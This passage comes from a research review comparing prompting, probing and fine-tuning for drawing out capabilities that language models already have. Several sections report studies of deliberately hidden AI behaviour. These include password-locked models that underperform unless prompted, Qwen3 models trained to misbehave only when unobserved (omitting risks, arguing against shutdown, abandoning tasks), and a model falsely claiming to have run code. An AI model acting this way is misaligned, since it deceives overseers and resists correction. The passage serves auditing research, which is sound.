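| Fine-tuning with a two-example prompt | 63% (all) | 75% (all) | 77% (90%) | 84% (30%) | 88% (none) |
| Fine-tuning with the confidence loss | 59% (all) | 69% (all) | 76% (90%) | 82% (90%) | 86% (none) |
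| Fine-tuning with uncertainty sampling | 60% (all) | 70% (all) | 79% (90%) | 82% (90%) | 87% (none) |

Take the $257 column. If an experimenter buys *N* labels and 90% of them are weak, the cost is

0.9*N* × $0.10 + 0.1*N* × $1 = $0.19*N*.

A budget of $257 buys about 1,350 labels if 90% of them are weak, with $122 spent on 1,217 weak labels and $135 on 135 clean ones. The same budget would buy 257 labels if all were clean, or 2,570 if all were weak. At $1,025, a mixture with 30% weak labels contains about 421 weak and 983 clean labels, and the weak ones account for 4% of the cost.

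Uncertainty sampling spends the clean-label part of the budget on the examples the student model is least certain about after training on weak labels. It scored highest at $257, but its two-point lead is about as large as the variation between training runs. The project also has to pause between the two stages while somebody labels the chosen examples.

The price of weak labels matters as much as the method. With a $65 budget, fine-tuning with a two-example prompt reached 75% when weak labels cost 10 cents each and 59% when they cost 50 cents. The budget covered 650 weak labels at 10 cents, but at 50 cents the best mixture had only about 106 weak labels and 12 clean ones.

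These accuracies are somewhat optimistic. For each budget, the table shows the mixture that scored best on the test set, and an experimenter without clean test labels could not have identified it. The weak labels may also have been unusually good, because the supervisor labelled the 8,000 examples it had trained on along with up to 50,500 new ones. Both problems affect all the fine-tuning rows, so they should distort comparisons between those rows less than they distort the accuracies themselves.

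### Why two examples helped and prompting alone did not

Adding two weakly labelled examples to the prompt improved fine-tuning by five points at a budget of $65, made no difference at $257, and added one or two points at higher budgets. Mallen and Belrose attribute the gain to salience, meaning that the examples lead the student's activations to contain more information about the task, so fine-tuning needs fewer labels to pick it out.

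The two worked examples were probably especially useful here because the student began training with a randomly initialised output layer, which discards its zero-shot answers. With the examples in the prompt, the model is already set to output a 0 or a 1 by the end of the question, which gives the new output layer a clearer signal. With enough labels, fine-tuning makes the task clear without the examples.

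Using clean labels instead of weak ones in the prompt, or changing the number of examples, made little difference, but using clean labels for fine-tuning mattered a great deal. This fits the finding that prompts with random labels can work nearly as well as prompts with correct ones.

At the 50-cent price and $257, the two-example prompt appeared to help even more, raising accuracy from 63% to 73%. But the 73% score had a standard deviation of ten points, so this is poor evidence of a bigger effect.

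Few-shot prompting alone stayed at 58% as the budget grew because memory and prompt length limit how many labels it can use. Fine-tuning has no such limit and kept improving. The table shows the best score available within each budget, and prompting had reached its best by $5, which buys 50 weak labels. With labels at 50 cents each, prompting scored 52% with $5 (ten labels) and 58% with $17 (34 labels).

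Why the plateau was so low is less clear. The answer words, "0" and "1", get their meaning only from the examples, and wrong labels make that meaning harder to infer. Any tendency to favour one answer would also have lowered accuracy, and the student's fairly small size may have contributed.

Fine-tuning was also tested on students of different sizes using MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Clean training sets of 256 and 1,024 examples did not reliably draw out the capabilities of Llama 3 8B, but they drew out most of those of the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 92% with about ten examples. It had already had extensive further training and kept its original output layer, so its size may not explain the result. If larger students need fewer labels, they should reach the quality-dominant regime on smaller budgets.

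### All three methods on one task

Two studies compared prompting, probing and fine-tuning on the same questions, and both treated their labels as correct. Hase and colleagues used easy questions for training and hard ones for testing. For Llama 2 70B, prompts with eight or ten easy examples recovered 70–100% of the gap. Probes and a memory-saving form of LoRA, each trained on 160 examples, gave broadly similar results, except that LoRA recovered less on school maths.

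Similar recovery means that all three methods lose about the same share of their potential accuracy when the training questions are too easy. Their accuracy can still differ, because each method had its own ceiling. The loss grew with the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions. On college science questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%.

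The researchers also used probes to weigh label quality against difficulty. They mislabelled hard questions twice as often as easy ones, and found that easy questions were the better training set once about 10% of them were mislabelled. Easy questions were also better more often than not when hard ones cost twice as much to label.

More recently, Galatolo and Beloucif compared the methods on picking which of two chatbot replies was preferred, using Qwen 3 0.6B and three preference datasets. The prompted model used no labels, while the probe and a LoRA classifier were trained on the same 500 labels.

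| Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Linear probe | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| LoRA classifier | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |

The probe scored higher on two of the three datasets, but its lead on HH-RLHF was only about a point, and the classifier led on Nectar by ten points. The classifier's average was slightly higher, at 66.4% against 65.0%. Neither method is clearly better at this model size with 500 labels, although the probe takes far less compute to train.

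Prompting improved greatly with model size on two of the datasets. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 85.0% on Nectar without any labels, almost the same as the LoRA classifier on the smaller model. But on HH-RLHF no prompted model did better than chance, so a larger model doesn't always make prompting sufficient.

### Probes against prompts on newer models

Probes also matched or beat prompts on small models in other recent work. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had small models grade answers to maths and science questions. Probes on the models' activations beat prompting the same models on every task, usually with fewer than 100 training examples for each grade, and raised average F1 scores by more than 20% on most tasks. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) fitted probes to Llama 3.2 3B to detect persuasion in conversations, using about 100 examples per class. The probes did as well as or better than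 zero-shot prompting of the same model. These prompts had no labelled examples, so part of the probes' advantage may come from having labels to learn from.

With a large model, prompting can work best even at that disadvantage. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify conversations in which a chatbot's answer could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. The test data came from six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health, so the classifiers were tested on unfamiliar text. The probe used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

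The probe had a higher average AUROC than several medium-sized models, including prompted Llama 3.1 8B and both prompted and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. But it did worse than zero-shot prompting of Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose activations it read. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B also tended to do better than the probe, despite having about a ninth as many parameters as the 70B model. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the dangerous ones and the best prompted or fine-tuned model caught 55%.

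Adding 32 examples from the test datasets to the probe's training improved it significantly, and with more examples it overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The probe's initial deficit therefore reflects both the unfamiliar data and the method. A prompt that describes the task carries over to new text more easily than a probe fitted to one style of example.

Probes that used only the last token did consistently badly, while the best ones combined information from the whole conversation. The last token is a more natural choice for the question-answering tasks that EleutherAI and the OpenAI team tested, but the choice of tokens is another part of a probe's design that can lead to a poor score.

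GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the scores measure agreement with its labels. McKenzie and colleagues labelled samples by hand and found high agreement with GPT-4o. Combining a probe with a language model worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

### Current models with 500 clean labels

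The most recent comparison, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), covers a much wider range of tasks. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the predictor in each of 24 language-processing papers from 2024–2026 with Jev, a commercial model that answers a question by giving a probability for each of a fixed set of options. They wrote the questions from the papers' label definitions and kept the original tests.

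Without any labels, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on only 4 of the 38 where the paper's method had trained on the task's labels, so most of the 12 were against methods that had not. Jev did best on yes/no judgements and lost on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels.

The researchers then tested several methods on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short, giving each method the same 500 clean training labels, plus 376 to 1,000 for validation. They defined the gap as the difference between Jev's zero-shot score and the score of the paper's method.

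| Method | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Correcting Jev's bias towards some answers | 23% |
| Improving Jev's questions | 72% |
| Fine-tuning a small text classifier | 59% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% |

The method for improving the questions falls between prompting and probing. A language model proposed new questions over four rounds, and a logistic regression learned to predict the label from Jev's answers. A question could therefore be useful even if Jev answered it wrongly, as long as the wrong answers differed between classes. Ordinary prompt optimisation, which scores a question by whether the model picks the right answer, closed 35–40% of the gap on eight of the tasks.

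The first and last rows of the table use different models, but another test compares prompting and fine-tuning on the same model. When Qwen3.8-27B answered the questions developed for Jev, it closed 65% of the gap measured from its own zero-shot score. LoRA on that model closed 97%, but of the gap measured from Jev's score. Fine-tuning was probably still ahead, even for a current model with good prompts. In raw accuracy, fine-tuning beat Jev with improved questions by an average of only 3.7 points.

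The researchers developed the question search on eight of the 13 tasks, looking at those tasks' test results as they worked. They then chose the other five by a fixed rule, and the median on those was again 72%. The 95% interval over all 13 tasks is wide, at 41–97%.

Zero-shot prompts often failed because a label's name did not show how annotators had used it. In one dataset, annotators applied "Incitement to Violence" to posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and used it for 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150. Šuppa and Kopčan judged that such unstated conventions were the main problem on 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev lost. But writing these conventions into the questions raised scores by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the whole procedure, so the labels must have supplied other information too.

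### Controlled studies of prompting and fine-tuning

Earlier comparisons of few-shot prompting and fine-tuning often contradict each other. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute this to unequal conditions. Some studies that found fine-tuning better gave it more examples or used a different size of model for it, and some that found prompting better stopped fine-tuning after one epoch.

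Ghosh and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples of an artificial language, made of strings of symbols that follow a hidden grammar. They tested whether a model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with one mistake. Across 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning usually did better. With 512 examples, every fine-tuned model had an AUROC above 0.99. Prompting results varied far more. With up to 32 examples, prompting averaged 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families but only 0.59 for Llama 3. This may partly explain why prompting did so badly for Mallen and Belrose, whose student was a Llama 3 model. When Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules for the test, neither method had an advantage.

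Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, got nearly the opposite result. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, invented facts and asked it to draw conclusions from them. In one dataset, about fictional celebrities, the model was fine-tuned on sentences that gave a name and then a description. It almost never produced the right name from the description afterward, but it was right nearly every time when the same sentences were in its prompt instead. Prompting also did better on simple logical deductions. Fine-tuning matched and sometimes beat prompting when the researchers had the model write out the consequences of the facts and added those to the training data.

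Ghosh and colleagues tested the model on more strings of the kind it had trained on, while Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it could use a fact in a form it had not seen. A yes/no task whose training and test examples come from the same dataset is more like the first. Both studies used material that the models could not have seen in pretraining, so they show how well each method teaches something new. Neither study included wrong labels. They matter for elicitation mainly because they suggest that when fine-tuning does better than other methods, the reason may be that the model learned something new.

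### Where the results agree

Most studies that varied model size found that prompting improves with size. Its accuracy was close to chance for the smallest models, weak for Llama 3 8B, and competitive with plain fine-tuning for the largest GPT-4-family students. With several hundred labels or more, fine-tuning was usually the most accurate method, and this was still true for a 27-billion-parameter model from 2026.

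The results on probes appear to conflict because the studies used different baselines, and a probe can beat zero-shot prompting but still lose to fine-tuning. The recent successes are mostly against zero-shot prompts on small models, while EleutherAI's poor results are against fine-tuning. EleutherAI's probes also learned from weak labels, while the more successful ones learned from human labels or labels from a much stronger model.

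The table lists the comparisons from the smallest student to the largest. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of its models, so their positions are approximate. A dash means the comparison did not include the method on that student with those labels. The OpenAI team did train probes on weak labels, but in a separate experiment from its test of prompting. No row compares all three methods on the same weak labels, or tests each method with a few hundred weak labels on a student larger than 8 billion parameters.

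| Student | Labels | Prompting | Probe | Fine-tuning | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 500 clean | At chance, without labels | Led on two of three datasets | Led on one | Galatolo and Beloucif |
| Smaller GPT-4-family models | Weak; five in the prompt, full set for training | Behind | — | Led | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 weak, or 17 clean for the same money | Led, at 58% | — | At chance | Mallen and Belrose |
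| Llama 3 8B | About 650 weak | 58% | — | Led, at 75% with a two-example prompt | Mallen and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B | Weak, full set | — | Usually behind | Led | EleutherAI |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 500 clean, plus validation | 65% of the gap | — | Led, with 97% | Šuppa and Kopčan |
| Llama 2 70B | Clean but easy; up to 10 in the prompt, 160 for training | 70–100% of the gap | Similar | Similar, except on maths | Hase and colleagues |
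| Llama 3.3 70B | From GPT-4o, on unfamiliar text | Led, without labels | Behind | — | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | From GPT-4o, with added examples from the test datasets | Behind | Led | — | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Largest GPT-4-family models | Weak; five in the prompt, full set for training | Level with plain fine-tuning | — | Led, with the confidence loss | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* |

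## Telling a capability drawn out from one newly taught

When fine-tuning beats prompting, the training may have drawn out an ability that the prompt didn't, or it may have taught the model something new. The scores look the same either way. In Mallen and Belrose's tests, Llama 3 8B scored 58% with few-shot prompts and 75% after training on about 650 weak labels. The 17-point gain could come from an ability the model already had or from something it learned from the labels.

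A student that outperforms its weak supervisor did not necessarily have the capability before training. If the supervisor's errors are random, a student with no prior ability at the task could learn it from enough labels and become more accurate than the labels themselves.

Fine-tuning clearly teaches a model some new things, such as the unstated labelling conventions that Šuppa and Kopčan found in many datasets. A model can't learn a private convention without examples, and fine-tuning can provide thousands.

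Someone who only wants an accurate classifier can ignore whether a method draws out a capability or teaches it, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can already do or hopes to use the same method on tasks that people can't label well. The labels for those tasks contain too little information to teach the model, so a method that succeeded by teaching would probably fail.

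### Hiding a capability on purpose

An experimenter can be sure that a capability is present by taking a model that has it and training the model to hide it. Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models this way:

1. Take a strong model and, for some tasks, train it further until it does the task well.
2. Train a much weaker model to imitate the strong one, so that it makes a real attempt at the task but does it badly.
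3. Train a copy of the strong model to give strong answers when the question comes with a password, and the weak model's answers when it doesn't.
4. Try to recover the strong answers without using the password.

The score without the password is the floor, and the score with it is the ceiling. The whole gap between them is ability the model already has, whereas an ordinary ceiling can include things the model learned from the clean labels.

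| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Maths problems | DeepSeek 7B Math | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | Reference explanations |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct answers |

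On the three writing tasks, one demonstration was often enough, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. Yes/no labels resemble the MMLU answers, so a student that needs several hundred of them may still be using an ability it already had rather than learning a new one.

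The team also fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, which performed better than the locked models did without the password but worse than they did with it. The fine-tuned models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own performance with the password. This is the usual weak-to-strong result, but here we know the model already had the missing ability, so the shortfall is a failure of elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, a method that might have underestimated what the model could do.

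Another experiment used demonstrations from only part of a task. Fine-tuning on one area of maths restored performance in the others as well as fine-tuning on all of them did. Fine-tuning on one group of MMLU subjects also improved performance on the rest, though the size of the gain depended on the subject. This transfer usually occurred even when each area had its own password. The fine-tuning probably didn't teach the model the other subjects, since biology examples, for instance, contain very little about law.

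Prompting has almost no chance of working in these tests, because step 3 trains the model to answer badly unless the password is there. For MMLU, the locked model also learned to answer badly after seeing a correctly answered example. It had no such training on maths, but few-shot prompts still didn't help. Guesses at the password worked only if they were very close to it. Password-locked models can therefore show whether training recovers capabilities that prompts miss, but they can't provide a fair comparison of prompting and training.

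Locked models may also make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a little more fine-tuning could easily undo a lock that was added that way. One test of this used small models trained to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Some were locked from the start of training and others afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but all of them eventually unlocked.

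The strong behaviour was also unusually salient, because the researchers had trained the models to produce it whenever the password was present. A capability that no one has trained a model to show could be harder to recover, so recovery from a single demonstration is probably close to the best case.

### Measuring what the labels taught

Counting labels is a crude way to measure teaching, since one worked solution can give a model more information than a hundred yes/no answers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) counts bits of information instead. If a model gives the correct label a probability of *p*, that label carries −log₂ *p* bits. A label carries 1 bit if the model gave it a 50% chance, 3 bits if the chance was 1 in 8, and almost none if it was 99%.

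The excess description length (EDL) of a training run on *n* examples is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of label *i* just before the model first trains on it, and *L* is the average cost of a new label for the finished model. The sum measures how much the labels surprised the model during its first pass through them. Subtracting *n* × *L* removes the surprise that would remain after training. The difference is the information that the model took from the labels and can use on new examples. Calculating it requires only the training log and the final test loss.

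In a toy example of elicitation, a model can already add but hasn't been told what kind of reply the experimenter wants. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". Suppose there are eight equally likely kinds of reply, each giving a different response. The first label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and identifies the right kind, so later labels take no bits. The EDL is therefore 3 bits however many examples follow.

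In a toy case of teaching, the model has to learn *K* unrelated concepts, and each example is about one of them, chosen at random. A label costs 3 bits if the concept is new and nothing if the model has seen it before. The expected EDL is

3 × [*K*(1 − *q*ⁿ) − *n* *q*ⁿ], with *q* = 1 − 1/*K*.

*q*ⁿ is the share of concepts that the model has not seen after *n* examples. With *K* = 100, a model that has trained on 100 examples has seen about 63 concepts and used 190 bits to learn them. It would still need 3 bits on 37% of new questions, or about 110 bits per hundred questions. The EDL is the difference, 80 bits.

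| Labels | Eliciting: total bits | Eliciting: bits per label | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.015 | 179 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

When training elicits a capability the model already has, the information per label falls from the start, because each extra label repeats what the first ones made clear. When training teaches a new capability made up of 100 concepts, the information per label rises at first, because an example of one concept is of little use to a model that lacks the other 99. It peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept and then falls, because most new examples cover something the model has already learned. Someone who began measuring at 500 labels would see a fall in either case and could mistake teaching for eliciting.

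Real tasks can blur these shapes. A model that has to learn both an answer format and a new skill may pick up the format first, so the information per label falls before it rises. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL also depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so experimenters should keep these the same across the runs they compare.

Weak labels also complicate EDL. If 20% of them are wrong at random, even a perfect model would have a loss of about 0.72 bits per label, but this loss appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out. A supervisor's systematic errors do not cancel when the test labels come from the same supervisor, because a student that learns these errors has absorbed information that predicts the test labels, which raises the EDL. It is simpler to calculate EDL from the clean-label run that sets the ceiling. That run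 is worth checking anyway, since training can raise the ceiling itself. Shrivastava and colleagues' ceiling rose by about ten points between 2,000 and 30,000 training examples, probably because the extra examples taught the model something new.

The toy cases only illustrate the idea, but experiments support it. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and instruction following. It reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

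The most convincing evidence comes from changing what a model already knows. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a later task that depended on it changed from a teaching pattern to an eliciting one and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. When they shuffled the labels, EDL dropped almost to zero. If a few bits remain after shuffling, the model has probably learned the answer format from the shuffled labels.

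### How small a change is enough

A very small change to a model's weights can encode little of a new skill, so if it raises the score a lot, the model probably had most of the skill already. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested this by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training as few as 10–100 recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The share of the gap recovered rose with the number of trained parameters along a logistic (S-shaped) curve. This pattern held across model families, sizes and kinds of task.

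At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store 200 bytes, about the length of two sentences, which is far too little to hold a course in mathematics. But closing half of the gap does not necessarily mean drawing out half of the skill, because a small change could correct a base model's habit of answering "Yes" to everything without affecting what it knows about the subject. Measuring the gap from a well-made few-shot prompt, or using AUROC, would remove much of this effect.

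We can measure prompts, training data and weight changes in the same unit, program length. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask how short a program with access to a model can be and still reach a given score on a task. The length includes any prompt, training examples or new weights in the program, all compressed, but not the model itself. Some programs of 151 kilobytes achieved strong results with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

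The program length needed depended heavily on the stage of training. Randomly initialised models could not reach strong scores. Pretrained models could, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers' further training, far shorter programs achieved the same scores. The pretrained models evidently contained much of what the tasks required, yet a gigabyte of adaptation is hard to call light. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off and instead report the whole trade-off between length and score. Finding a short program is good evidence that a capability was drawn out. However, the reported lengths are upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist, so failing to find a short one is only weak evidence that the capability was newly taught.

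A fixed threshold in bits would not work, because the information a dataset adds depends on the model. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained LoRA adapters on the same three datasets for each of seven base models, then compressed each adapter as far as they could while keeping 90% of the improvement on held-out data. The compressed size varied substantially between models, and so did the ranking of the datasets by that size.

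The same team found that compression can also remove the effects of bad training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems with correct final answers but working taken from other problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. After they compressed the adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than before fine-tuning. Much of the damage lay in a few strong directions of the update, which compression weakened. This is encouraging for weak supervision, but the result depended heavily on the compression settings, and someone with only weak labels would not know which to choose. When the team cut the adapter down to one direction, accuracy was 81.4% with one bit per number and 39.6% with 16 bits.

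### Control models and control behaviours

Since there is no universal threshold, the experimenter needs something to compare with. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, provide a design for this. They studied behaviours instead of capabilities. All their models could produce the behaviour in question, such as flattering a user whose reasoning is faulty, but only some had a hidden tendency to do so. The procedure is as follows:

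1. Collect a few hundred examples that show the behaviour openly.
2. Fine-tune the model on them for 100 steps, changing only a random fraction of the trainable weights, and score the behaviour on new prompts every ten steps.
3. Repeat with other fractions, up to 100%.
4. Divide each score by the score at 100%.
5. Do the same with a control model that lacks the tendency, or with control behaviours that the model has no tendency to show.

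A model with the hidden tendency should reach a high score with fewer trainable weights than a model without it. Nearly every model learns the behaviour when all the weights are trainable, and none learns anything when too few are, so the difference usually shows up somewhere between 3% and 25%.

In the first test, Kane and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3 8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies. Each copy had a different fault, such as leaving out obvious risks or arguing against being shut down, and each had a control that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the faulty models from their controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five cases. In a second comparison, four of the five models learned their own fault almost as well when 5% of the weights were trained as when all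 of them were, but this was not true of the other faults. The exception was the model trained to leave tasks unfinished.

Another team had built seven models with hidden behaviours from Qwen3 14B, and the method also distinguished these from the original model. The training examples were only related to each hidden behaviour. For instance, the researchers tested a model that was sceptical of AI regulation using examples that called for rapid deployment. The researchers chose these seven models partly because their behaviours were clear, so these were not the hardest cases.

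Three further tests used tendencies that nobody had planted deliberately:

| Model | Known tendency | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Expressing distress in long conversations | Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma needed 15–25% of the weights to match its full score; the others fell short at 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | The same | Answering in Greek; mentioning birds constantly | About 5% was enough for distress; the control behaviours needed at least 25% |
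| Qwen3.6 35B | Claiming to have run code that it had not run | Lashing out at the user; recommending hard drugs | With 5% of the weights, 0.64 of the full score for the false claims and 0.00 for both controls |

In the last case, an earlier large search had found prompts that produced the false claims but none that produced either control behaviour, so two very different methods agreed. The useful fraction varied from test to test, even for Gemma's distress, so testing only one fraction chosen in advance could miss the effect.

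Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a tendency, or compare it with other auditing methods under realistic conditions. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. Applying it to capabilities is a further step, because a model that can flatter but doesn't habitually do so differs from one that lacks a skill altogether.

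### Three controls for a comparison

An experimenter comparing prompting, probing and fine-tuning can borrow from all of this work. The controls below need clean labels for scoring, so they only work on tasks where someone knows the answers.

**One test is to train a model that lacks the capability on the same labels.** A smaller model from the same family is the easiest choice. If it improves as much as the student, both models are probably learning the capability from the labels. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes a case where smaller models did not. Fine-tuning on 29 pieces of reasoning written by the model DeepSeek R1 substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse after training on the same examples. The large model also improved a lot with a rank-1 LoRA,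 which has 0.03% as many trainable parameters, so the number of weights that training could change doesn't fully explain the difference.

Larger models may simply learn faster, however. A second task with an invented rule, which neither model can have met in pretraining, would measure this, much as control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In this made-up example, the numbers are the labels each model needs to reach 70% accuracy:

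| | Real task | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 40 | 500 |
| Smaller model | 600 | 700 |

The student needs 15 times fewer labels than the smaller model on the real task, but only 1.4 times fewer on the invented rule. Faster learning explains little of its lead on the real task, so the student probably had much of the needed capability beforehand.

Plotting recovery against the number of labels can help distinguish eliciting from teaching. The plot should start at one or two labels and increase by a constant factor, using the same weak labels for the student and the control model. A curve that rises early and then stays flat suggests eliciting, while one that is still climbing after thousands of labels suggests teaching. Where the curve rises is harder to interpret, since the password-locked models needed hundreds of MMLU answers to show what they already knew. Leaving a few topics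 out of the training labels and testing on them separately also helps. If the model improves as much on those topics as on the training topics, the gain is hard to explain as new knowledge about them.

**The experimenter can plot recovery against the number of trained parameters** by fine-tuning random subsets of the weights, from a handful up to all of them, and drawing the same curve for a control model or an invented rule. On a yes/no task, a student that guesses scores 50%, so if full fine-tuning reaches 80%, Kane and colleagues' ratio would already be 0.63 for an untrained student. PGR measured from the student's own floor would be zero. The results should include the whole curve, because reporting only the fraction that best separates the student from its control would favor a chance result, as would reporting only the best of 20 layers.

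## Testing whether the method found the right concept

The controls for teaching can show that a model already had the ability a method brought out, but not that this was the ability the experimenter wanted. Suppose that popular opinion is correct on 90% of the statements in a benchmark. A classifier that predicts what most people believe, rather than what is true, would score 90% and be wrong whenever most people are. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 92%, its PGR would be 94%.

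A method can also pick up tone, length or style instead of truth. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists confounds that earlier work found in truth probes, including answer length, cues in the question and correlations specific to one dataset. Weak labels make the problem worse when the people who supply them share the popular opinion.

### Alice's opinion

The first clear demonstrations concerned probes trained without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction along which a model's answers to a statement and its negation are consistent and confident. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can meet this condition. Let *h* be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, for instance 1 if the question has an even number of letters.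 A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

on every question, which is the lowest possible. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could represent every such feature, or that training would find it. But it does mean that consistency alone can't explain why CCS would find the truth. What it finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

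The researchers then added distractions to film reviews that a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, had to classify as positive or negative. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes predicted the random word perfectly. In another, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with clean labels still worked well, so the activations did contain the right answer.

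In a subtler version of the experiment, the prompt conveyed Alice's opinion only through examples, in which she answered correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate.

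Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. A probe could instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's stated opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. The probe failed either way, but only a probe that tracked Alice's beliefs would suggest that a model's representation of other people's beliefs is easy to mistake for the model's own knowledge.

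### Three tests of prompts and probes

Few real datasets contain a random word like "Banana", so Canavan and colleagues used more natural distractions. They also tested prompting as well as probing. They gave the base model unlabelled examples of the task, labelled examples of a much easier task, or both. The table lists the methods.

| Family | Methods without correct labels for the task | Ceiling |
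|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Zero-shot; few-shot with random labels; bootstrapped few-shot, which reuses the model's own answers as examples | Few-shot with correct labels |
| Probing | Random direction; CCS; first principal component; probe trained on easy questions; ensembles and combinations of these | Probe trained on correct labels |

The first test added features that might be more salient than the truth. Llama 3.1 8B had to decide which of two solutions to a GSM8K maths problem was more correct. For each problem, the researchers picked one solution at random and either mentioned in the prompt that a professor agreed with its answer or changed that solution's punctuation or tense. They also used two datasets that already contained competing features. LIAR contains political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning, and Civil Comments contains news-site comments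 that may be toxic, sexually explicit or both.

The second test varied the balance of the training set. Besides maths solutions, it used Ctrl-Z, a set of ten-step command sequences in which an AI agent either did a system administrator's task or tried to download and run malware. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, since someone looking for rare misbehaviour might have few or no examples of it.

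The paper plots individual scores against the ceilings and gives the main results in words as ranges and exceptions:

| Test | Result for methods without correct labels | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | Most lost over 10 points of accuracy | — |
| Changed punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points | — |
| Changed tense | Most stayed within 2 points | — |
| LIAR, asked about accuracy | Labels matched political leaning better than accuracy | Ensembles of principal components |
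| Civil Comments, asked about sexual content | Labels matched toxicity about as well or better | Bootstrapped few-shot prompting |
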